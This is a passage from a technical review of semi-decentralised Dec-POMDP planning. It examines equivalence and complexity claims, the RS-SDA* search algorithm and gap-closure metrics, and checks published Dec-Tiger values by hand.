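Each agent can tell whether sharing has happened, because after sharing its memory contains more than its own action and observation. When the chance of sharing depends on the state, whether sharing happened is evidence about the state.

Suppose the stairwell is full of smoke, and the first robot is waiting there with a 60% belief that the second robot is there too. Even with both robots in the stairwell, the radio fails a quarter of the time. If no contact occurs, the probability that the second robot is there drops to

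$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 27\%.$$

When an agent hears nothing, it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of silence in that state and rescales the results to sum to one. If the radio were perfectly reliable in a state, that state's probability would drop to zero.

A planner could use this by having the second robot return to the stairwell by stage 4 only if it has found a clear route to the person. If the radio is reliable, the first robot can then infer from silence at stage 4 that there is no clear route yet. Roth's rule does not use silence in this way.

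Silence isn't always informative. In *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026), each spacecraft updates its belief using its own observations, its past manoeuvres and the absence of newly shared information. But the spacecraft share information on a timetable that the planner knows in advance. When no contact is scheduled, silence is certain whatever the state, so it doesn't change the belief.

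Contact can also be informative, so the usual ranking of the three regimes can have an exception. Suppose the smoke prevents the robots from telling the stairwell from a corridor. If their radio works only in the stairwell, they know when they make contact that they have arrived. If it works everywhere, they cannot infer their location from contact, and their pooled observations may not reveal it either, so the team with the more limited radio could do better. The MPOMDP value is therefore guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the central controller also knows, or can infer from the joint history, when the limited radio would have worked. The Dec-POMDP value is always a lower bound. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' results, the semi-decentralised value never exceeds the centralised one.

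### The same problem as an ordinary Dec-POMDP

An ordinary Dec-POMDP can also represent the stairwell radio. In the simplest case, the radio transmits only the latest readings. If each robot has two possible readings, its observation set needs six entries: two for its own reading without contact, and four for the possible pairs of readings with contact. The observation function gives the pairs positive probability only when both robots are in the stairwell. Kim and colleagues model their spacecraft this way. Both spacecraft receive a common measurement at each contact and a null value between contacts, and the state dynamics stay the same.

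Sharing whole histories is much harder to represent, because an observation function depends only on the current state and the joint action. It can't deliver the second robot's reading from three stages ago unless the state still contains it. The state must therefore include a log $\ell$ of all readings since the last contact, and a marker $c$ for whether the robots are in contact now. The new transition function is

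$$T'\bigl((s', \ell', c') \mid (s, \ell, c), \bar a\bigr) = T(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, O(\bar o' \mid s', \bar a)\, \Pr(c' \mid s', \bar a),$$

where $\ell'$ is the old log with $\bar o'$ added, or $\bar o'$ alone if the robots were in contact at the previous stage. The probability of $c'$ comes from $F$. If $c'$ indicates contact, each robot observes the whole log. Otherwise it observes only its own new reading and the lack of contact. The log doesn't need to include actions, since each robot can work out its partner's actions from the partner's readings and policy.

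This conversion is exact, but the resulting model can be enormous. In a ten-stage problem, an action can depend on nine rounds of readings. With two possible readings per robot, there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible full-length logs for every original state, and a robot's observation set needs an entry for each log. The SDec-POMDP describes the same problem with the original states and observations plus a sharing rule. It also makes explicit that the planner can return to planning with beliefs after each full exchange.

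### Checking the equivalence claims

Al-Husseini and colleagues state that the SDec-POMDP is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP, the MPOMDP, communication with a fixed delay of $k$ stages, and the Dec-POMDP-Com. They call two models equivalent if each can be mapped to the other, and they argue separately for the equivalence of the models, of the models with their policies, and of the resulting values. However, their definition does not limit how much larger a problem may become when it is converted.

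The Dec-POMDP and the MPOMDP are special cases of the SDec-POMDP. If every $\tau_i$ is always positive, the blackboard stays empty and each agent follows its local policy, as in a Dec-POMDP. If every $\tau_i$ is always zero, all agents share everything at every stage, as in an MPOMDP. The proof for the MPOMDP sets the sojourn times to one, but the selectors share only at zero, so the proof should set them to zero instead.

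The reduction from the SDec-POMDP back to the MPOMDP is weaker. It adds the blackboard as an extra agent, puts the sojourn times into the state, and adds every possible sequence of actions and observations to the observation set. The state and observation sets should both be finite, but the observation set is infinite without a fixed horizon, and the state set is infinite if sojourn times can be any positive number. Fixing the horizon and counting sojourn times in whole stages makes both sets finite.

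A more serious limitation is that the reduction restricts the central controller to policies that simulate the separated agents, so that agent $i$'s action depends only on $m_i$ whenever $\tau_i$ is positive. A controller restricted in this way achieves the same value as the semi-decentralised team. But an MPOMDP solver doesn't enforce this restriction. It would let each robot's action depend on the other's unshared readings, and would usually find a better policy that the real robots couldn't carry out. The proof shows that an MPOMDP can express any given semi-decentralised policy and its value, but not that the two problems have the same best value or are equally hard.

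If it did, every Dec-POMDP could be treated as an SDec-POMDP without sharing and then turned into an MPOMDP. If that conversion were also quick to compute, a NEXP-complete problem would reduce to a PSPACE-complete one and the two classes would be equal, which almost no complexity theorist expects. For comparison, Pynadath and Tambe turn a team with free communication into a single-agent POMDP without adding histories or restricting the policy, so solving the single-agent problem gives the team an optimal plan.

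Al-Husseini and colleagues reuse the same enlarged model for the reduction to the Dec-POMDP. It has histories in its observation set but not in its state, so the observation function has no record to copy them from. Separated agents need this record, whereas a central controller already remembers the joint history. The construction with a log in the state supplies the record. Each agent then observes exactly what it would learn by sharing, and the policy needs no restriction.

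### The delay proof and the cost of messages

To represent a delay of $k$ stages, Al-Husseini and colleagues let the blackboard record every action and observation at once, and change the memory selector so that agents can read only entries at least $k$ stages old. This works, but the delay comes entirely from the new selector and $F$ plays no part in it, so the result is about a wider family of models with adjustable selectors.

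In the other direction, the proof sets $k = 0$ and then refers to the construction of an SDec-POMDP within a Dec-POMDP. But by the paper's definition, an agent at stage $t$ knows the others' histories up to stage $t - k$, so $k = 0$ means full and immediate sharing, which is the MPOMDP. The Dec-POMDP instead requires $k$ to be at least the horizon $h$. Setting $k = h$ and using the log construction repairs the proof for a finite horizon, but with an infinite horizon, no finite $k$ prevents all communication.

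The argument for the Dec-POMDP-Com relies on Seuken and Zilberstein's result that adding penalised messages to a Dec-POMDP does not change what it can express. The SDec-POMDP has no separate penalty for sharing, but a modeller can add a "transmit" action, make $F$ allow contact only when an agent takes it, and subtract a penalty for it in $R$. The agents then decide whether contact is worth the penalty, though they always exchange whole histories and can't choose a short message.

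### How hard it is to plan for occasional sharing

The finite-horizon SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP, and there is a direct argument for this. Al-Husseini and colleagues instead infer that the SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete from these equivalences, which doesn't follow because the mapping can make a problem exponentially larger.

SDec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, because any Dec-POMDP can be converted into one. The modeller copies the Dec-POMDP's components and chooses an $F$ that never allows sharing. This takes very little time and leaves the best value unchanged. Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-hard.

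The other half shows that a computer could guess a policy and check it in exponential time, as NEXP requires. This assumes, as Bernstein and colleagues do, that the horizon is shorter than the number of states, and that a finite table gives $F$ in whole stages. With two agents, each stage has one joint action, one joint observation and one of four possible sets of agents in contact, so there are at most $(4\,|\bar A|\,|\bar O|)^h$ possible sequences of events over $h$ stages. For each sequence, a policy needs at most one entry per agent and one for the blackboard, so the computer can guess and write down the policy in exponential time. Once the policy is fixed, the state, the memories and the sojourn times together form a Markov chain with exponentially many states. The computer can work backwards through this chain to find the policy's expected reward and compare it with the target $K$.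 Pynadath and Tambe use the same two steps to show that planning with costly messages is NEXP-complete.

Occasional sharing therefore doesn't make the worst case easier, because the model includes teams that never share. If all the agents were instead certain to share at least once every $d$ stages, for some fixed $d$, private histories would never cover more than $d$ stages. At each contact, the planner would need only a small table of local rules for the current belief, and it could try the possible tables one at a time, reusing the same memory. This would put the problem in PSPACE, along with the MPOMDP.

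An exact plan has to cover long gaps in communication even when agents are likely to share information at each stage. For example, if they share with a probability of 75% at every stage, the plan still has to cover a gap of nine stages, which has a probability of about four in a million.

### Could actions already affect communication?

Al-Husseini and colleagues argue that in earlier models of costly, delayed, noisy and intermittent communication, "control does not in turn directly influence communication", meaning that the agents' actions and the resulting states do not affect their future ability to coordinate. They say this influence is what distinguishes semi-decentralised systems, and they repeat the claim in the version published at the AAMAS conference on multiagent systems in May 2026.

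This is true of many earlier models but not all. In Spaan and colleagues' small maze, Melo and colleagues' query areas, and interaction-driven Markov games, agents could already improve or lose contact by moving.

Pynadath and Tambe's model is an even earlier counterexample. The cost of a message in their model, $R_\Sigma(s, \sigma)$, depends on the state $s$ as well as the message $\sigma$. They represent a team without communication by making this cost infinite in every state. If the cost is instead infinite only when at least one robot is outside the stairwell, and zero otherwise, the model is very close to the stairwell radio. The robots can then influence their future communication by moving. The main difference is that the modeller must supply a separate message for every history the robots might want to send.

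The equivalence claims also weaken the case that the SDec-POMDP is new. If the Dec-POMDP-Com can express every SDec-POMDP, it can also express problems in which actions affect communication. The SDec-POMDP's novelty must then lie in how directly it describes these problems and how well a planner can use the description.

There is a good case for that kind of novelty. Spaan and colleagues' method is exact only when no delay exceeds one stage, and Melo and colleagues' agents receive only each other's current local state and plan with a simplifying assumption about their teammates. The SDec-POMDP allows gaps in communication of any length, merges whole histories afterwards, and lets contact depend on both states and actions. Al-Husseini and colleagues also provide an exact algorithm for it, RS-SDA*. Al-Husseini and Singh make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that few methods let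 agents plan jointly while running whenever they can communicate.

### What the model assumes about the channel

The basic SDec-POMDP assumes that broadcasts are instantaneous and noise-free. Contact may not occur, but when it does, every agent in contact receives everything correctly. The amount of data does not affect transmission time, so two robots that have been apart for fifty stages can exchange their histories as quickly as two that have been apart for one.

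To fit this assumption, Kim and colleagues treat communication between spacecraft as a single event without delays. In reality, a spacecraft sends data to a ground station, the operators exchange it, and the result goes back up to both spacecraft. A plan based on this simplification may rely on information before it can arrive.

The planner must also be given $F$ in advance. If the plan relies on the radio working in the stairwell but thick walls block it there, the robots will make useless trips and may misinterpret silence.

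Finally, all agents in contact belong to one group and use one blackboard. This makes no difference for a team of two. But suppose two robots can communicate with each other in the basement and two others can do so on the roof, with no link between the pairs. All four sojourn times are zero, so the selectors would pool all four histories. Al-Husseini and colleagues note that semi-decentralisation can include several separate communicating groups, but the selectors they define don't track which agents can reach which others. Modelling separate groups would require a blackboard for each group and a sharing rule that specifies which agents are connected.

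## Computing the plans and comparing the three regimes

To measure the value of occasional contact, a researcher has to compare optimal plans for the three regimes. If one plan is suboptimal, the difference between two values may only reflect a poor search. Al-Husseini and colleagues compute semi-decentralised plans with RS-SDA* ("recursive small-step semi-decentralized A*"). It extends RS-MAA*, an exact algorithm for Dec-POMDPs, which extends MAA*, the search algorithm Szer and colleagues presented in 2005.

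### Searching through unfinished plans

A* is a general method for finding the best solution without building every solution. MAA* applies it to joint policies. The search starts with an empty policy and adds one stage at a time. A policy that covers only the first few stages is a partial policy, and its children are all the policies that agree with it and cover one more stage. Each partial policy $\varphi$ gets a score,

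$$F(\varphi) = V(\varphi) + H(\varphi),$$

where $V$ is the exact expected reward for the stages it covers and $H$ is an estimate of what the team can still earn. MAA* keeps a list of the policies it may still extend. It repeatedly takes the one with the highest score and puts its children on the list. When the policy with the highest score is a complete one, the search stops.

This policy is optimal if $H$ is admissible, which means that it is never lower than what the best continuation would earn. Suppose a complete policy reaches the top of the list with a score of 12. Its score includes no estimate, so 12 is its true value. Any policy the search hasn't built yet would extend a partial policy on the list, and all of those score 12 or less. Since their scores are never too low, no extension of them can have a value above 12. If estimates could be too low, a partial policy leading to a value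 of 14 might score 11, and the search would stop too early. Estimates that are too high only make the search longer.

The usual way to get an admissible estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem. Szer and colleagues assume that after the stages already planned, every agent can see the true state. The rest is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which is quick to solve. They also tried a tighter estimate, in which the agents learn the true state only once and MAA* solves the remaining decentralised problem. On the broadcast-channel problem, this cut the number of policy pairs evaluated at horizon 4 from 33.6 million to 16.8 million.

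Even with better estimates, the main obstacle is the number of children each partial policy has. With two agents, three actions and two observations, each agent has four possible observation sequences at the third stage. The planner must pick an action for each of the two agents' eight sequences at once, so each partial policy has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ children. At the fifth stage, each has $3^{32}$, or about 1.9 quadrillion.

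### Smaller steps, fewer histories and tighter estimates

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RS-MAA*, which breaks each of these huge steps into small ones. A small step fixes one action for one agent after one observation sequence, for instance "if the first robot has heard a knock from the west, it goes west". Each partial policy then has only three children, but the third stage takes eight levels of the search tree instead of one. The bottom level can still contain all 6,561 combinations, but the search saves work by dropping a bad choice early, before building the thousands of combinations that contain it.

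The second improvement, which Koops and colleagues took from earlier work, is lossless clustering. Two local histories of an agent belong to the same cluster if they give the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. The same action is then best after both, so the planner can make one decision for both without changing the best achievable value. Suppose two robots only listen, and each reading depends only on the person's location. Hearing west and then east gives a robot the same probabilities as hearing east and then west. After $t$ rounds of listening, a robot's $2^t$ possible sequences form only $t+1$ clusters, one for each possible number of knocks heard from the west.

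On the tiger problem at horizon 7, RS-MAA* took two seconds with clustering and ran out of memory without it. Clustering helps much less when every history leaves an agent with different probabilities.

Koops and colleagues also use a recursive estimate. It assumes that the agents share all their observations exactly once, after $d$ stages, and never again:

$$Q_d(\varphi) = V_\varphi(b,d) + \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau)\, \max_{\pi} V_\pi(b_\tau, h-d).$$

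The first term is the expected reward over the first $d$ stages, starting from belief $b$. In the second term, $\tau$ is a joint observation history of those stages and $b_\tau$ is the belief it produces. The maximum is over all policies that keep the later actions already fixed by $\varphi$. Finding each maximum means solving a Dec-POMDP with a shorter horizon, so RS-MAA* can call itself to do it. The easier problem is itself semi-decentralised, with one exchange at a set time.

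Assuming that the agents share information earlier keeps the estimate closer to the true value, because less is revealed, but leaves longer problems to solve. On the tiger problem at horizon 8, the program took two seconds in total when sharing was assumed after three stages and 3,355 seconds when it was assumed after one. It ran out of memory when the assumed exchange came as late as the partial policy allowed.

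Two shortcuts reduce the computation the recursion needs. The algorithm stops a subsidiary search after $M$ partial policies (200 in the tests) and returns the highest score still on its list. That score is an upper bound on the true answer, so the estimate stays admissible. The algorithm also memoises each result with the belief, the remaining horizon and the actions already fixed, and reuses it when the same combination recurs. With all these changes, the longest horizon solved exactly on the tiger problem rose from 6 to 12.

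### What RS-SDA* changes

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent always acts on its own local history, whereas a semi-decentralised team also makes joint decisions whenever its members are in contact. At each stage, RS-SDA* therefore uses the sharing condition to divide the possible histories into those the team reaches with sharing and those it reaches without. It chooses one joint action for each joint history with sharing, and otherwise one action for each agent's local history. If contact depends on the state, beliefs about the state also differ between the two sets, because the presence or absence of contact is evidence about the state.

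RS-SDA* clusters joint and local histories separately. It groups joint histories that produce the same belief, but groups local histories only if they meet the stricter condition from RS-MAA*.

The shared part is easier to evaluate because the planner can use backward induction over beliefs, working from the last stage to the first as it would for a central controller. The algorithm stores the resulting MPOMDP values for reuse. These values assume that contact lasts until the end, so they are too high if contact may break off. A* can still use them safely, because overestimates don't make it discard the best plan.

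The score of a partial policy combines the two parts. If $\rho$ is the probability of reaching the stage without sharing, the estimate for the remaining stages is

$$H = (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{shared}} + \rho\,H_{\text{unshared}}.$$

Al-Husseini and colleagues describe the unshared term as the "exact decentralized value" and argue that the estimate is admissible because each term solves an easier problem. But a team out of contact now may regain contact later, so the value of never sharing again can be too low, and the estimate would then not be admissible. The unshared term therefore has to allow for later contact. The algorithm can do this because the recursive function in their pseudocode takes the sharing condition as an input.

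Their definition of a complete policy raises another doubt. It has a blackboard policy for joint observation histories and a local policy for each agent that depends only on that agent's own observations. If the definition is taken literally, a robot that loses contact would stop using what it had learned from its partner, although the SDec-POMDP lets it keep that information. To use all the available information, a policy needs a separate local rule for each combination of shared history and later private observations. If the program uses the paper's definition, it finds the best policy of that form, which may have a lower value than the semi-decentralised optimum.

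### One expansion, step by step

Suppose a missing person is equally likely to be west or east of two robots. The search for a plan has already fixed the first stage, in which both robots listen. Each robot's reading is right 75% of the time, independently of the other's. The radio then works with a probability of 60%, wherever the person is. One stage remains, and the team earns 10 if both robots go to the person's side and nothing otherwise.

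RS-SDA* first lists what may have happened:

| First robot hears | Second robot hears | Chance that the person is west | Probability, with contact | Probability, without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | West | 90% | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| West | East | 50% | 11.25% | 7.5% |
| East | West | 50% | 11.25% | 7.5% |
| East | East | 10% | 18.75% | 12.5% |

Next it forms clusters. With contact, the two middle rows lead to the same belief, so three joint decisions remain. Without contact, each robot has two local histories that can't be merged, so there are four individual decisions.

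Before making any of the seven decisions, the algorithm needs an optimistic score, which it can compute by assuming that the robots learn each other's readings even without contact. Under this assumption, the robots earn 9 on average when the readings agree and 5 when they conflict, so the score is $0.625 \times 9 + 0.375 \times 5 = 7.5$.

The joint decisions come first. If both readings point west, both robots go west. Splitting up in that case would earn nothing and lower the score to about 5.8. If both readings point east, both robots go east. If the readings conflict, the robots can go either way as long as they go together. With the best joint actions, the score stays at 7.5.

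The individual decisions come next, one robot at a time, starting with the first robot, which goes where it heard the knock. The score still doesn't fall, because the estimate is calculated as if the second robot could adapt to what the first one heard. But the second robot needs a single action for each of its own readings. If it hears west and goes west, it adds $0.125 \times 9 = 1.125$ to the expected reward, from the cases where the first robot heard west too. Going east would add only $0.075 \times 5 = 0.375$. The same holds in reverse when it hears east, so the unshared part is worth 2.25 instead of the estimated 3, and the score drops to 6.75.

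This policy is now complete and 6.75 is its exact value. If another partial policy on the list scores 7.2, the algorithm has to extend that one before it can stop. It can ignore anything that scores 6.5.

In the last stage, RS-SDA* picks the best actions directly. At an earlier stage, it would create nine children for each joint decision and three for each individual decision. A single path through the seven decisions would produce $3 \times 9 + 4 \times 3 = 39$ partial policies, while making all seven decisions in one step would produce 59,049.

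Al-Husseini and colleagues publish such counts for two agents with three actions and two observations, before any clustering. They number the first stage 0.

| Algorithm | Levels at stage 2 | Partial policies at stage 2 | Levels at stage 4 | Partial policies at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-MAA* | 8 | 24 | 32 | 96 |
| RS-SDA* with everything shared | 16 | 144 | 256 | 2,304 |
| MAA* | 1 | 6,561 | 1 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

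The small-step numbers include only the children along one path from the top of a stage to the bottom. A search that often switches between branches creates many more. Al-Husseini and colleagues treat the first two rows as lower and upper bounds for RS-SDA*, but a stage that the team may reach either with or without contact needs both kinds of decision. At stage 2, the two kinds together make 24 levels and 168 partial policies.

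Despite its larger numbers, the centralised problem is usually easier to solve, because the search rarely has to go back and revise a choice.

### Giving up the guarantee

Exact search still fails at long horizons. Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, notes that guaranteeing a value within a fixed percentage of the optimum is also NEXP-hard. But in practice, a search without such a guarantee can often find good plans quickly.

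*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) describes a method that uses sliding-window memory, in which an agent's action depends only on its last $k$ observations. With two possible observations and $k = 3$, an agent needs at most eight rules at any stage, compared with 512 at the tenth stage under full memory. The method also merges windows when this doesn't lower the value of the best policy with sliding-window memory.

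Even so, A* can spend all its time on short partial policies, because more of their score is an optimistic estimate. Koops and colleagues therefore limit the search to about $L$ extensions per stage. After $5L$ extensions, for example, it discards partial policies that cover fewer than roughly five stages. This ensures that it finds a complete policy within $hL$ extensions. The estimates then don't have to be tight, as long as they rank good partial policies above bad ones. One version looks only a few stages ahead and assumes the highest possible reward for every later stage.

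A separate search computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few stages. The gap between this bound and a plan's value is the most that the plan could still improve. For a box-pushing problem at horizon 100, the best plan found had a value of 2,433.5 and the upper bound was 2,453.4, so the plan was within 1% of the optimum. Exact methods had reached only single-digit horizons on that problem.

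The method did worse on a grid problem where the best long plans begin with actions that bring no immediate benefit. This could be a serious weakness in semi-decentralised problems, because travelling to a meeting point takes time and helps only later. Al-Husseini and colleagues also mention an approximate version of RS-SDA*, which they hope to improve by combining advance planning with search during execution. Other planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all.

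### When the three values must be in order

A team that plans optimally can always ignore extra shared information, so sharing cannot lower the value:

$$V_{\text{dec}} \le V_{\text{semi}} \le V_{\text{cen}}.$$

The ordering holds only if all three regimes have the same transitions, observations, rewards, horizon and starting belief. The semi-decentralised robots' value could fall below that of robots without a radio if they alone were penalised for each exchange, or rise above the centralised value if they alone had better microphones. Contact must also not reveal anything about the state that the centralised team can't work out, as in the example of the smoke-filled stairwell. The ordering applies only to optimal plans, because a team with an approximate plan may do worse after gaining information if the search becomes harder.

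Al-Husseini and colleagues and Koops and colleagues (2023) both give optimal decentralised values for the same four problems at three horizons each. All twelve pairs of values agree to the precision of the tables, which is good evidence that the newer program uses the standard rules when agents don't share. This comparison doesn't test the rules for sharing.

### Measuring the share of the gap

Al-Husseini and colleagues summarise their medical evacuation result at horizon 7 by giving the semi-decentralised value as a percentage of the centralised value. This percentage can make communication look useful when it adds nothing, because a team that never communicates may already come close to the centralised value. In one version of their Mars rover problem, the semi-decentralised team and a team that never communicates both reach 93% of the centralised value at horizon 6.

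A better measure is the share of the gap closed:

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{semi}} - V_{\text{dec}}}{V_{\text{cen}} - V_{\text{dec}}}.$$

$G$ is 0 if occasional sharing adds nothing and 1 if it is as good as constant sharing. For the Mars example, $G = 0$. For the two listening robots, the plan values are 5.625 without contact, 6.75 with the unreliable radio and 7.5 with constant contact. The unreliable radio reaches 90% of the centralised value but closes only 60% of the gap between no contact and constant contact, so $G = 0.6$.

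The percentage also depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. If the robots received 10 extra points for a routine task that they always complete, the percentage would rise from 90% to about 96%, although the radio would be no more useful. $G$ would still be 60%. When all the values are negative, as in the firefighting problem, the percentage is hard to interpret because a worse plan gets a higher percentage.

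$G$ is undefined when the decentralised and centralised values are equal. When they are close, even a high $G$ means only a small gain, so a fair comparison also gives the size of the gap. With approximate planning, $G$ comes out too low if the search finds a suboptimal semi-decentralised plan, and too high if the suboptimal plan is the decentralised or centralised one.

### The test conditions

Al-Husseini and colleagues ran all their tests on one desktop computer with a 12-core processor. They stopped a run after 20 minutes or when it needed more than 16 GB of memory. For every problem, they allowed at most 200 partial policies in a subsidiary search and used a sharing depth of three stages for the estimates, matching the main configuration of RS-MAA*. The published table covers horizons from 3 to 10.

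Under these limits, occasional sharing sometimes made planning much faster and sometimes much slower. On the tiger problem at horizon 10, the decentralised plan took 271 seconds and the semi-decentralised one took less than a second. In the Mars example with $G = 0$, the decentralised plan took 4 seconds and the semi-decentralised one took 143. Al-Husseini and colleagues attribute such slowdowns to clustering that merges few histories.

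Two values in the table come from runs that exceeded the memory limit, and a search that runs out of memory has not proved that its best plan is optimal. The first is the decentralised value for box pushing at horizon 5. Koops and colleagues report the same number, having solved that case in six seconds with a sharing depth of two. The second, the semi-decentralised value for medical evacuation at horizon 8, has no independent confirmation.

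## Two agents and a tiger: sharing after both listen

The most widely used test problem for separated agents, Dec-Tiger, has only two states, three actions and two observations, so its published values can be checked by hand. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted it from a single-agent problem. A tiger is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability, and riches are behind the other. At each stage, each agent listens or opens one of the doors. Roth's tiger experiment used a variant in which the agents hear less accurately.

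If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the problem resets, with the tiger again equally likely to be behind either door. Both agents then hear a sound unrelated to the tiger's position. An agent that was listening gets no sign that its partner opened a door.

| Joint action | Reward if the tiger is left | Reward if the tiger is right |
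|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | 20 |
| Both open the right door | 20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | 9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | 9 | −101 |

Opening the same door without any information averages −15, so the agents do better to listen first. This depends on the penalty of 50. Nair and colleagues also define a version with no penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Agents who always open that door together average 10 per stage. Listening would lower the current reward by 12 and could raise the next one by at most 10, so they should never listen, and a radio would not help them.

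SDec-Tiger, the version by Al-Husseini and colleagues, keeps the standard rewards but lets the agents share their histories with probability 0.75 whenever both listen. No other joint action lets them share. The paper's description also gives the hearing accuracy as 0.75, whereas Nair and colleagues use 0.85.

### Two stages by hand

With two stages and a hearing accuracy of 0.85, the agents should listen first in all three regimes, which gives a reward of −2. The regimes differ in what the agents can do next.

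With constant sharing, the agents compare what they heard. They heard the same side with probability

$$q = 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745.$$

The tiger is then on that side with a probability of about 97%, and opening the other door together has an expected reward of

$$G = \frac{0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50}{0.745} \approx 17.886.$$

If they heard different sides, the two readings cancel out and the agents should listen again. The centralised value is therefore

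$$-2 + 0.745 \times 17.886 + 0.255 \times (-2) \approx 10.82.$$

Without sharing, each agent is 85% sure where the tiger is but doesn't know what its partner heard. For the second stage, an agent has nine possible rules, because it can respond to each of the two sounds with any of the three actions. None of the 81 pairs of rules does better than listening again. These are the most plausible ones:

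| Second stage without sharing | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Both agents listen, whatever they heard | −2.00 |
| One always listens; the other opens right if it heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listens | −4.75 |
| Each opens right if it heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listens | −5.81 |
| One always listens; the other opens the door opposite the sound | −7.50 |
| Each opens the door opposite the sound it heard | −12.18 |

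An agent that opens a door alone gains 9 in 85% of cases and loses 101 in the rest, for an average of −7.5. If both agents act on what they heard, they find the riches together 72% of the time, which adds 14.45 to the average, but they open different doors 25.5% of the time, which subtracts 25.5. So an agent that has heard something but couldn't share it should listen again, and the decentralised value is −4.

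The semi-decentralised team gets to compare readings three times out of four and otherwise listens again:

$$-2 + 0.75 \times (0.745 \times 17.886 - 0.255 \times 2) + 0.25 \times (-2) \approx 7.11.$$

This closes exactly 75% of the gap between −4 and 10.82, the same as the chance of sharing, because only one exchange can affect the result. With more stages, a failed exchange does less damage. The agents lose a stage by listening again, but the next successful exchange covers both rounds of readings.

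### The published values

Al-Husseini and colleagues report these values for longer horizons:

| Horizon | Decentralised | Semi-decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 30.90 | 53.47 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |

At face value, occasional sharing closes only 40% to 43% of the gap. That is surprisingly little for agents that can share three times out of four, especially since they can make up for failed exchanges later.

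The decentralised column is correct for a hearing accuracy of 0.85. Its values can be rebuilt from short rounds in which each agent listens a few times, opens a door if its own readings point clearly enough to one side, and then starts counting again. In the shortest useful round, the agents listen twice, and each opens a door at the third stage only if it heard the same side both times. An agent gets two correct readings with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225 and one of each with probability 0.255. Combining these probabilities for two agents gives an expected total of

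$$-4 + 0.522 \times 20 + 0.368 \times 9 - 0.033 \times 100 - 0.011 \times 101 - 0.065 \times 2 - 0.0005 \times 50 \approx 5.19.$$

The terms after −4 cover, in order, the cases in which both open the right door for the riches, one does so while the other listens, they open different doors, one opens the tiger's door alone, both listen, and both open the tiger's door. The same method gives the values of longer rounds:

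| Length of round | When an agent opens a door at the end | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stages | Both readings agree | 5.1908 |
| 4 stages | All three readings agree | 4.8028 |
| 5 stages | At least three of four readings agree | 7.0265 |

At the start of each round, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, whether or not an agent has just opened a door. The agents use only the readings from the current round, so the total value is the sum of the values of the rounds. At horizon 8, a three-stage round and a five-stage round give 12.217. At horizon 9, three three-stage rounds give 15.572. At horizon 10, two three-stage rounds and a four-stage round give 15.184. All three sums match the published optima to five decimal places.

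These rounds also explain why the value drops from horizon 9 to horizon 10. Nine stages divide evenly into three short rounds. A tenth stage makes one round longer and slightly less valuable, and the agents have no penalty-free action to fill the extra stage.

The original RS-MAA* program gives the same three optimal values, and Koops and colleagues also take the problem from Nair and colleagues. With a hearing accuracy of 0.75, the three-stage round would be worth −6.12, worse than the −6 from listening three times. The values in the decentralised column therefore can't have been computed with the accuracy in Al-Husseini and colleagues' description.

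### Full sharing at two hearing accuracies

The other two columns can also be checked by hand. The following calculation is not in Al-Husseini and colleagues' paper, but it reproduces all six values.

With full sharing, the agents need to know only how far their pooled readings favour one side. Let $V_r(0)$ be the best expected reward with $r$ stages left when both sides are equally likely. Let $V_r(1)$ be the same quantity when the agents have just heard the tiger on the same side after starting from an even belief. Then

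$$V_r(0) = -2 + q\,V_{r-1}(1) + (1-q)\,V_{r-1}(0),$$

$$V_r(1) = G + V_{r-1}(0) \quad \text{for } r \ge 3.$$

In the first equation, both agents listen. With probability $q$ they hear the tiger on the same side; otherwise their readings cancel and they return to an even belief. In the second equation, they together open the door opposite the side they heard, collect $G$ on average and face a new tiger.

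The second equation doesn't apply with two stages left. If the agents opened a door immediately, they could only listen at the last stage, for a total of $17.886 - 2 = 15.886$ at an accuracy of 0.85. It is slightly better to listen first and open a door at the last stage. A second agreement on the same side raises the expected reward from opening to 19.932, while a second agreement on the opposite side restores the even belief. This gives

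$$V_2(1) = -2 + 0.7014 \times 19.932 + 0.255 \times 17.886 - 0.0436 \times 2 \approx 16.45.$$

From these starting values, each further horizon takes one line of arithmetic. At an accuracy of 0.75, for example, $V_3(0) = -2 + 0.625 \times 12.462 + 0.375 \times 5.375 \approx 7.80$. The results are:

| Quantity | Hearing accuracy 0.75 | Hearing accuracy 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 0.625 | 0.745 |
| $G$ | 13.000 | 17.886 |
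| $V_2(0)$ | 5.375 | 10.815 |
| $V_2(1)$ | 12.462 | 16.453 |
| $V_8(0)$ | 27.215 | 47.717 |
| $V_9(0)$ | 30.905 | 53.474 |
| $V_{10}(0)$ | 34.724 | 60.510 |

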